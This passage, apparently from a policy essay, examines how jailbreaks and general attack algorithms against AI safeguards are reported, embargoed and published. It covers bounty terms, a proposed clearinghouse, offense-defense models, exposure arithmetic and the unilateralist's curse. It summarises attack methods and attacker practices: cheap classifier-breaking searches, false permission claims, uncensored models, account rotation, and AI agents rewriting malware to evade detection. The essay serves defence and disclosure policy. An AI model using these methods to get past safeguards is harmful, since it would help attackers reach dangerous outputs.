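| CERT/CC | Anyone | An embargo, typically 45 days, which depends on the researcher's cooperation | CERT/CC, for its own notes | The full findings, normally once the embargo ends |

Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, but researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the programme is more open than the company's biology bounty because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline, so Anthropic needed to show that it took reports seriously. Safety could also explain the difference. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen recipe. That justifies stricter secrecy about the answers a biology jailbreak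 produces, but not permanent silence about the jailbreak itself once the developer has blocked it.

Google's feedback tools suit an ordinary user who sees an offensive reply. The user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in a particular country. Google doesn't acknowledge the unsafe ratings or promise to act on the forms. Neither tool has a place to describe a method, so someone with a general attack algorithm could report only one of the answers it produced. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

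Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover one product, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak when the bounty is closed has to wait or report it elsewhere. The prizes may also wrongly favor prompts over the algorithms that generate them. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. A researcher with a general attack algorithm could compete for that prize with a single prompt and would have little financial reason to share the algorithm.

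Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a different kind of channel called 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from researchers. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic* is a typical notice. The public version describes the tactic in a few sentences, while customers who pay for 0DIN's "Threat Feed" get the full prompts and can test their own products against them. Whether this counts as managed access depends on how carefully 0DIN checks who its customers are and why they want the prompts, because a subscription fee alone would not deter a well-funded attacker.

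### Secrecy agreements and the researchers who avoid them

Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy, because anyone who sees a powerful jailbreak on social media can use it until the developer blocks it. But OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that neither company's terms clearly let a researcher warn a second developer whose models have the same weakness. As a result, only one company might learn of the jailbreaks that most need to be shared among developers.

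Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the technology forum Hacker News raised similar objections to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. One said the work was very much in their area, but that signing was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away, and the companies don't publish figures on this.

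Researchers who avoid the bounties take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks most developers' usage policies, so anyone who reports a jailbreak is also admitting to a violation. Companies often promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme.

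Companies may have legal reasons to avoid receiving reports. If a jailbreak later contributes to a disaster, a record that the company was warned could help victims show that it was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this may explain why some reports go unanswered. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it, since reports would also go unanswered if safety teams were overworked.

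Some people who find jailbreaks never intend to report them. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes people who hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't block them before they can be used. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher with no well-paid legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market. The temptation to sell is greater with a general attack algorithm, because its owner can produce and sell another jailbreak after the developer blocks the first.

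Others tell the public that a jailbreak exists but keep the method to themselves. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who is known for posting jailbreaks openly, withheld a technique said to work on every model. If it does, withholding it was sensible, because no single company could have protected everyone. But withholding a method also leaves developers unable to fix the flaw and outsiders with no good way to judge the claim. A month earlier, Anthropic had publicly disputed a jailbreak claim made soon after Fable 5's release, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. An independent body that could test jailbreaks privately would have been useful in both cases.

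Another researcher came across a universal jailbreak while building tools to monitor AI models. Worried that even a general description might let someone rebuild the prompt, the researcher first reported it to the developers that had a reporting channel, then published only an outline. The prompt combined techniques that were already public, so the outline probably gave attackers little they could not have worked out themselves. Other developers, including those with no reporting channel, could learn from it that this combination was worth testing.

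### How a clearinghouse would work

The first proposals for improving reporting concerned companies' own programmes. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI backed public reporting programmes in September 2025, they advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports would take a lot of work.

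That March, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and more than 30 co-authors, had proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so that a researcher could write one report and send it to several developers. It also called for broader disclosure programmes, with legal protection for people who follow agreed rules, and for a central body to pass reports to everyone affected.

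Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the most detailed plan. In the short term, they want each developer to accept reports year-round and publish its grading standard. An independent expert should hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should approve the decision and count it in published statistics. Secrecy agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

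A longer-term proposal is to hand much of this work to a clearinghouse. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on six companies' models. She proves her identity to the clearinghouse and accepts limited secrecy terms. Its staff grade the jailbreak by a standard that all the leading developers helped to write, and ask outside specialists to check whether the models' answers are dangerous. The clearinghouse then tells all six companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time and sets an embargo. During the embargo it helps the companies share fixes, for example by storing examples that they can all use to train their classifiers. Afterwards the researcher publishes with credit and receives a reward from a fund the companies pay into. The clearinghouse also publishes how many jailbreaks people have found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

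A clearinghouse would have avoided some of the problems with CERT/CC's 2025 notes, because all the affected companies would have had the same notice and the public would have known which ones had made repairs. But a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services, and reports could leak from any company that received them. The clearinghouse would need better security than most of the researchers who report to it have.

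Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. The next person who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models could use it instead of searching for someone to tell, as Kuszmar had to. But the tool can't make developers reply, and CERT/CC already turns away some valid reports because its staff lack the time.

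Developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks, under an agreement the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its member companies to share information about weaknesses in their models. When the Forum announced the agreement in 2025, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covered most of the companies in CERT/CC's second note, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or the maker of Grok. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much the members use the agreement, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

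### When there is no repair date

These channels rest on an assumption from software security that the company will repair a reported flaw and the case will then end. Companies may never repair the flaws that a general attack algorithm exploits, so the process has to change in several ways.

The number of reports is one difficulty. FAR.AI used an AI model to generate jailbreaks automatically and found 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini, according to fast-feed. If FAR.AI had filed each one separately, SpaceXAI could have blocked all 448 prompts and closed 448 cases. Its repair record at a clearinghouse would have looked excellent, even if the same search could have found hundreds more jailbreaks the next day. A clearinghouse would do better to treat the algorithm as the flaw and its jailbreaks as evidence, and to keep the case open until someone had rerun the algorithm on the updated model.

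A clearinghouse could record progress by the time or money an attack takes, since the result of that second run would rarely be a simple pass or fail. BPJ needed about $330 worth of queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers. If a change raised that to $30,000, the algorithm would still work, but far fewer people could afford to use it. AISI had broken every leading model it tested by late 2025, but some took far longer than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted jailbreaks, and credited improved resistance to developers' work on their safeguards.

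The embargo would also need a different rule for when it ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing a "reasonable time to fix", but this gives little guidance when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. An open-ended embargo would let developers delay forever, which is why CERT/CC adopted deadlines. The embargo could instead last for a fixed period, which the clearinghouse could extend only if the developers show measurable progress, such as making the attack much harder to carry out.

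Even then, the clearinghouse would have to decide what the public could learn when the embargo ended. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule that researchers may describe their work in general terms would have suited BPJ, since turning the published idea into a working program still took a lot of skill. It would have worked badly for adversarial poetry, where the general description was most of the attack. The clearinghouse might have to keep some details private long after the embargo and give them only to researchers it had vetted, as IBBIS does with the redesigned toxins.

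Repairs would also be harder to share. The plan to train companies' classifiers on a common set of examples should work well against a prompt template, but the HarmBench experiments suggest that it would do much less against an algorithm, which keeps producing attacks outside that set. To get the full benefit, companies might need the algorithm itself. The clearinghouse would then be sending a working attack tool to every affected developer, including competitors and developers in countries that distrust each other.

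Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because they take long-term work to fix. That is a fair objection to a 45-day deadline for this kind of flaw, but a weaker objection to accepting reports. A developer that receives an attack algorithm can look for signs that someone is already using it, ban the accounts involved and test its next model against it before release, even if it never finds a complete fix.

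## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Researchers have released dangerous findings in very different ways, with very different amounts of warning:

| Case | Released | Withheld | Notice | Fix at publication | Known reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers (2012) | Both papers in full | Nothing, in the end | Months of government review | None beyond slow vaccines | A CDC inventory of mutations; no known attack |
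| Spectre and Meltdown (2018) | Full technical account | Little | 216 days for chipmakers, less or none for others | Partial | Many further variants from researchers; no major criminal campaign documented |
| GCG (2023) | Paper, code and some strings | Other strings | A few days | Only for the published strings | Standard test for defences; starting point for Claudini |
| Inception jailbreak (2025) | Description of the technique | Full prompts | 17 to 50 days, where recorded | Some services changed, details unclear | Kuszmar says the same prompts worked on Claude in 2026 |
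| Redesigned toxins (2025) | Paper | Sequences, detailed results and code, under managed access | More than a year for DNA companies | Yes, though incomplete | The same disclosure process, for other screening flaws |
| Adversarial poetry (2025) | The idea and a harmless example | The poems | Companies contacted, one replied | None reported | A follow-up paper from the same lab |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (2026) | Central idea and analysis | Code, key details and working text | At least six weeks | Partial | Replication by Anthropic and OpenAI |
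| Claudini (2026) | All attacks and code | Nothing | None mentioned | None | None known |

The table omits findings that their discoverers never disclosed. Keeping them secret may have worked well in many cases, but nobody can count those cases. The last column lists mostly other researchers, which is only mildly reassuring because someone who ran GCG on a private computer would leave no record of it. A developer who later saw the resulting jailbreak might not recognise that GCG had produced it.

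Past cases can't settle the question alone, so it helps to ask what makes a disclosure more useful to one side than the other.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each is right in some conditions, depending on how much a disclosure helps each side:

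| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

A program's published code belongs under "open source" if outsiders find flaws in it and attackers learn little new. A map of an army's minefield belongs under "military". A general attack algorithm usually belongs under "information sharing", because attackers can use it to break a safeguard and developers can use it to test one. A jailbreak that combines well-known tricks is closer to "public domain".

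Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work worse for computers than for armies. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can tell others to walk around it. Attackers on the internet can easily try again and again, so they soon find the pits. A defender can respond by filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that each attack is like a first attack. Hidden cameras are different because a trespasser can walk past one many times and learn nothing about it.

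Attackers can find a classifier's weak spots by trial and error, as BPJ did through hundreds of thousands of failed attempts, though account bans make each attempt more expensive. They can't learn the rules for monitoring across many requests as easily, because a user who gets an answer can't tell whether somebody will later review the account. A developer therefore gains more from keeping its monitoring rules secret than from hoping that nobody will find the gaps in its classifier.

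According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can reach them privately or order them to install a fix. The many organisations that run their own classifiers or open-weight models fit that description, but the leading AI developers don't.

### GPT-2 and the problem of repair

AI researchers had their first big argument about publication in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions. The company worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security.

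OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and build detectors. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said the models did carry dangers and that defenders therefore needed access to them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November.

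Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people on both sides of the debate had borrowed too freely from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches everyone over the internet. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, since it doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

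"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The same questions apply to defenders, along with three others: whether an effective solution exists, how many more people would work on one after publication, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

The answers to the questions about solutions weighed against publishing GPT-2. AI systems that imitate people exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from recognising colleagues by their voices. Detectors also have limits. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to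 detect until the team retrained the detector on them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh that harm.

Their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to attacks on AI safeguards. A company can update its classifier for all its users in an afternoon, whereas nobody can centrally change how much people trust the voices they hear. But if the weakness is basic to how classifiers work, the company has no complete fix to deploy.

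Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers gain most from a publication. The least capable can't use it, and the most capable could have made the discovery themselves. Those who gain most are in between, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", because they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have found it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea mainly helps people who are nearly good enough to have had it, while code helps people who couldn't turn the idea into a program.

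AI agents can write code for people who can't program, which can help less skilled people turn a published description into a working attack. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into reusable tests, and acknowledges that the system may lower the barrier to misuse. Withholding code from a paper therefore protects people less than it did in 2020.

### An example with invented numbers

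Neither model covers timing in much detail, though timing often determines whether a disclosure does harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research group discovers a general attack algorithm at month 0.

Attackers would find the method unaided at month 6. A redacted paper would let them rebuild it in three months, and a full paper with code would let them use it at once. Defenders need four months to build a fix after somebody tells them about the problem. If nobody does, they work it out for themselves and finish at month 12. Their exposure is the time during which attackers have the method and defenders have no fix:

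*exposure = month defenders finish − month attackers get the method* (or zero, if defenders finish first)

| Choice | Attackers get the method | Defenders finish | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Private report only | 6 | 4 if told, 12 if not | 0 if told, 6 if not |
| Redacted paper at once | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Full paper at once | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Private report, then redacted paper at month 4 | 6 | 4 if told early, 8 if not | 0 if told early, 2 if not |

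In the last row, attackers find the method themselves at month 6, before they could rebuild it from the paper at month 7, so the paper doesn't help them. Defenders who had no private warning start work at month 4 and finish at month 8.

Publication reduces exposure here because it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. The full paper saves defenders eight months and attackers six, so exposure falls by two months compared with not publishing. The redacted paper still saves defenders eight months but saves attackers only three, so exposure falls by five.

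Private notice followed by a redacted paper looks best, but this depends on what share of users the notified companies serve. If they serve 90%, the average exposure is 0.2 months. If they serve only 40%, it is 1.2 months, which is longer than the one month everyone faces when a redacted paper is published immediately. The two options give equal average exposure when the notified companies serve half of all users.

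Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the ranking altogether. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for defenders who got a private report and the second is for everyone else:

| Choice | Original numbers | Attackers already have the method | Attackers would never find it unaided | A fix takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Private report only | 0 / 6 | 4 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 |
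| Redacted paper at once | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Full paper at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Private report, then redacted paper at month 4 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 6 |

If attackers already have the method, immediate publication is best, because redaction achieves nothing and an embargo prolongs the danger for people who aren't told. If attackers would never find the method on their own, withholding it is safe and any form of publication adds some risk. If a fix takes ten months, publishing a redacted paper leaves people exposed for longer than not publishing, because attackers rebuild the method from the paper long before defenders are ready.

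If the redaction is so weak that an AI agent could fill the gaps in a day, the redacted paper would be about as dangerous as the full one, and the exposure would last four months instead of one.

Months of exposure are also a crude measure of harm because they don't count the attackers. If researchers stay silent, one skilled group might find the method and use it for six months. After full publication, 20 groups might use it for four months each, for a total of 80 group-months of attacks instead of six. Full publication would then do far more harm than silence, even though it shortens the exposure. The number of attackers matters most when unskilled people can run the published code.

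### How quickly defenders can respond

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that repairs can be quick. In *Rapid Response*, they tested how much a developer can do with a single example of a new jailbreak, using six known jailbreak techniques and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave a language model one successful example of each technique and had it write 1,000 similar attacks on other harmful topics. Then they retrained a classifier on these attacks, mixed with ordinary requests.

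The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same techniques, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions it had not seen. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from the extra attacks that the language model wrote. Without them, about 12% of the test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

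This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave in their dispute with Google over how long fixes take, but only for techniques that attackers don't adapt to the fix. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was searching for attacks that the retrained classifier missed. They note that attackers who learned how the response worked might design attacks to evade it.

Newer tests, including the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues and AISI's work on GPT-5.6, suggest that this limitation is serious. A developer can apparently fix one vulnerability quickly and still face the same problem the next week.

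Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. They also warn that rapid response is inadequate where a single answer could do great harm. It should work better against a hacker who needs a model's help for weeks than against someone who needs one set of instructions for a weapon.

This repair needs only one example, which a private report could have supplied, so the result gives little reason to publish a jailbreak for the developer's sake. But publication did make the research possible, because all six techniques came from published work. That benefit came later and went to the whole field, so it is easy to overlook when deciding whether to publish a single paper.

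The result also complicates MLCommons' advice. Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers the general reason a safeguard failed but withholding the benchmark's exact prompts, so that developers don't simply train on the test. That protects the benchmark, but Peng and colleagues needed a real example to start from. A tester could meet both needs by giving the developer a few examples and keeping the rest for later tests.

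Defenders benefit only if somebody turns a published attack into a defence, and researchers have more reason to publish attacks than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper has a clear story because it reveals a flaw in a trusted system. A defence paper has to argue that a system withstands attacks, and the next attack may prove it wrong. If journals and conferences favour attacks for this reason, attackers keep getting new methods while defences against them arrive late or not at all.

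### What attackers use

Threat reports contain little sign that criminals use published attack algorithms, partly because much simpler tricks still work. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt logs that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

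These logs come from attackers who carelessly left them where researchers could find them. Attackers skilled enough to run a search algorithm might also delete their logs. But developers, who can see attacks on their own services, report much the same. Google has caught attackers posing as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions to get answers from Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that state-linked groups were using similar false identities when looking for software flaws.

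The same report describes systems that attackers have built to register accounts automatically and switch between them to get around usage limits. These matter more for general attack algorithms, because an attacker with such a supply of accounts is much closer to being able to run something like BPJ.

Attackers adopt other kinds of published tools when these are ready to run. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some of them experimenting with a public add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out largely autonomous break-ins in 2025. Within a year, every type of attacker the company investigated was using similar methods, and free public software now reproduces much of the set-up. None of these tools generates jailbreaks, but their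 use suggests that attackers would try a convenient tool that did.

Some attackers also build their own generators. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. The group didn't need an academic paper to think of this method, which made blocking any one version of the malware as ineffective as blocking one output of GCG.

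Criminals publish jailbreaks for each other as well. In March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who goes by Trim posted a tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that within three months Trim was marketing a hacking tool based on the same techniques, built using access to Claude that cost $4. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes another forum user who shared a complete jailbreak with a demonstration and instructions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly teaching its members jailbreaking techniques to help design explosives and plan attacks.

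Academic papers seem to matter little to such attackers now, but this may change as safeguards improve. Someone who can get an answer by claiming to be a student has no reason to run a long automated search. Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one of its cases (an attempt to copy a model's abilities) involved models with weaker safeguards than Claude Fable 5's. Stronger safeguards may explain this, although Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that time. If simple tricks stop working on the best models, attackers who want to use those models will have more use for published algorithms. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) already describes attackers moving from basic prompting to teams of AI agents.

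Other attackers may avoid the safeguards by using an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, as one of the attackers in the Talos study apparently did. These models are easier to count than secret jailbreaks because people post them on public sites, often with "uncensored" in the name. A rise in their number after someone published a new removal method would be useful evidence, but only if it were adjusted for the number of new models available to modify. Even then, it would not show how many people used the models for harm.

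*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* makes a more direct comparison, using flaws in ordinary software. It found that attacks came sooner and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

### "Attackers would find it anyway"

Researchers often defend publication by saying that attackers would discover the method on their own. In the invented example, attackers do so in month 6, and this argument implies that they would do so closer to month 0. The argument is decisive if attackers would need almost no time, but much weaker if they would need six months, because that may be long enough for defenders to build a fix.

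It also tends to treat attackers as if they all had the same knowledge and skill. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering everyone who might misuse a finding, not just the most capable. A method that a few intelligence services already know can still be new to thousands of less skilled people.

If a method is easy enough for attackers to find, defenders might find it too. This weakens the arguments both for and against publishing, because neither side would learn much from the paper. Developers employ specialists, run their own automated searches and see their own logs, so they may well be ahead of most attackers. Anyone who argues that attackers would discover a method on their own but defenders would need a paper has to explain why attackers would find it first.

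When Swire circulated a draft of his model, Shostack responded in *Swire on Disclosure* by comparing the public, restricted and underground exchange of security information to three markets. Public information spreads easily and quickly, but it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the underground market works. Swire replied that attackers might need only enough information to get started, since they can keep trying until something works. If so, there is less reason to keep a finding secret.

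The argument is most convincing when researchers can show that attackers already use the method. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which analyses a well-known jailbreak, reproduces its text partly because jailbreaking communities already share such prompts freely, while few people outside those communities study them. For a new algorithm, researchers usually have only their own sense of how obvious it was, and ideas tend to seem obvious once explained.

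Research groups could provide better evidence on rediscovery by recording the date of each unpublished attack, for instance by publishing a hash, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Someone could later count how often two groups had found the same attack and measure the time between the discoveries. Compared with ordinary software bugs, attacks that agents can build by recombining published methods might be rediscovered much more often, and attacks that rely on a new principle much less often.

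A related argument is that other researchers will soon publish the same thing, so withholding it is pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise each can use the others as an excuse to publish. This works well as a rule for a conference or a professional body. It is harder to accept for a single group that knows a rival paper will appear next week, since withholding its own paper would protect people only until then. Even so, the group could agree on a common embargo with its rivals, as the teams that found Spectre and Meltdown did.

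### When nobody can fix the flaw

People cite the lack of a fix for an attack as a reason both to publish it and to withhold it. AISI gave this as a reason for announcing BPJ, while Anthropic's draft scale lets graders rate a jailbreak as more severe if it has no fix.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unpatchable", which can describe one component or the whole defence. Account bans, for example, may stop an attack that the classifier can't. A bank could decide not to let a vulnerable model read customers' emails, and a developer could delay a release. Owners of buildings with master keys also had a choice, though an expensive one. If a warning gives someone a useful choice, there is good reason to publish it even when the flaw will remain.

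However, a warning can leave out most of the method. A company deciding whether to trust a classifier needs to know that an attack beats it, what access the attack requires and roughly what it costs, but doesn't need the attack program itself. Researchers trying to invent a better defence may need the program to test it, but managed access could be enough for most of them.

The lack of a fix also changes how the harm from publishing adds up over time. Suppose attackers would discover a method in six months and nobody knows how to repair the flaw. Publishing the method today gives attackers at most a six-month head start. If publication also leads someone to find a repair in year three instead of year six, it removes three years of exposure. On these invented numbers, publishing is clearly better, unless the additional attackers do unusually severe harm in the meantime.

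If attackers would never have found the method, publication creates all of the exposure, which lasts until somebody finds a repair. The lack of a fix therefore favours full publication only if attackers would soon find the method anyway and openness makes a repair more likely. If either condition fails, the lack of a fix is a reason to publish a warning but withhold the method.

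## Who should decide what is published

Most researchers who find a general attack algorithm can publish it without asking anyone. A US government advisory board reviewed both bird flu papers, and Dutch officials demanded an export licence for one of them, but AI research has no comparable step. The researchers therefore decide by default, and others can influence them only by offering or withholding things they want, such as access to models, a place at a conference or protection from lawsuits.

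### Authors and the unilateralist's curse

Authors know their method better than anyone, including how hard it was to find and which steps a reader would struggle to fill in. They know much less about whether others have found it or what a developer's monitoring would catch. They also have a reason to publish, because they get little credit for an algorithm they withhold. Their record is mixed. The GCG team released its code after giving developers a few days' notice. Pliny, who usually posts jailbreaks openly, withheld one that was said to work on every model.

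Even careful, well-meaning authors can make bad decisions as a group. Suppose 20 research groups have found the same attack algorithm and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one group publishes is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

When several people can each decide alone to publish something, the decision tends to fall to whoever most overestimates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*) call this the unilateralist's curse. Lewis raised this problem about the horsepox paper. It resembles an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

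Nobody in the example is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, models each group's estimate of the value of publishing as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single group wrongly publishes about 16% of the time, but with four groups the chance that at least one does is about half. Groups can correct for this without talking to each other by publishing only if their estimate is above zero by a set margin. In one version of the model, that margin should be at least 0.54 standard deviations for two groups and one standard deviation for four.

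The 64% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same false belief, such as that developers had already fixed the flaw, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay near 5%. Also, if 20 groups have found a method, some attackers probably have too, so publishing it does less damage. The curse is therefore most worrying when several research groups have a method that attackers haven't yet found.

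Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, but had to stay because one giantess refused. If 20 reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. A majority vote makes both mistakes much less likely. With the same numbers, the chance that 11 or more reviewers are wrong is below one in a billion. Real reviewers share assumptions, so a majority would be wrong far more often than that, but one unusually bold or timid person could no longer decide the outcome alone.

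It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought developing it was a bad idea. A vote among groups that build attack algorithms would exclude researchers who avoid such work on principle, as well as the people a misused model might harm.

They also raise an objection to their own argument: much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, so a general rule of deference would slow progress. The post accepts that sharing weapons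 technology needs particular caution, but argues that in this area people already understand the harms and altruists acting alone matter little. One reader commented that the model assumes everyone wants the common good. That assumption may fail if some of those who favour silence are protecting a company's reputation.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often solve the problem. For example, a chemist can send a promising drug molecule on for testing despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse is mainly a concern for rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies. Attack algorithms can involve all three. No later trial catches a mistake once the code is public, so authors have good reason to seek a second opinion before publishing.

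### Developers

A developer can run the algorithm against its current safeguards and unreleased models, search its logs for signs that someone is already using it, and estimate how long a repair would take, but no outsider can do all three.

But a developer usually benefits from keeping an attack secret, because publication embarrasses the company and may lead to lawsuits or, as Anthropic found with Fable 5, government restrictions. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, warns of "the pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a risk to justify self-interested secrecy. She suggests that anyone who withholds research should still explain what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge the reasons. This is hard for participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties, who need the company's consent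 to publish anything.

A developer is also badly placed to decide for its competitors, because it may know that its own classifier now stops an attack but not whether theirs do. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to share with the US government, for independent testing, the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks. Officials could then check a claimed repair, although Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks were significant. Authors should generally take a developer's evidence about repairs seriously when they set an embargo, but they need not give the developer a veto.

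### Conferences and journals

Conferences and journals have influence because researchers need to publish in them. Their reviewers can judge whether an attack is new and whether the experiments show that it works, but few could tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

Conference committees may also decide too late, after an attack is already public. For the first round of its 2027 security symposium, USENIX, a computing association, set a deadline of 25 August 2026 for papers and promised decisions on 3 December, 100 days later. In the meantime, authors may post the paper online, give talks about it and disclose flaws to the public. They can ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens in August 2027, but this doesn't remove copies they have posted elsewhere.

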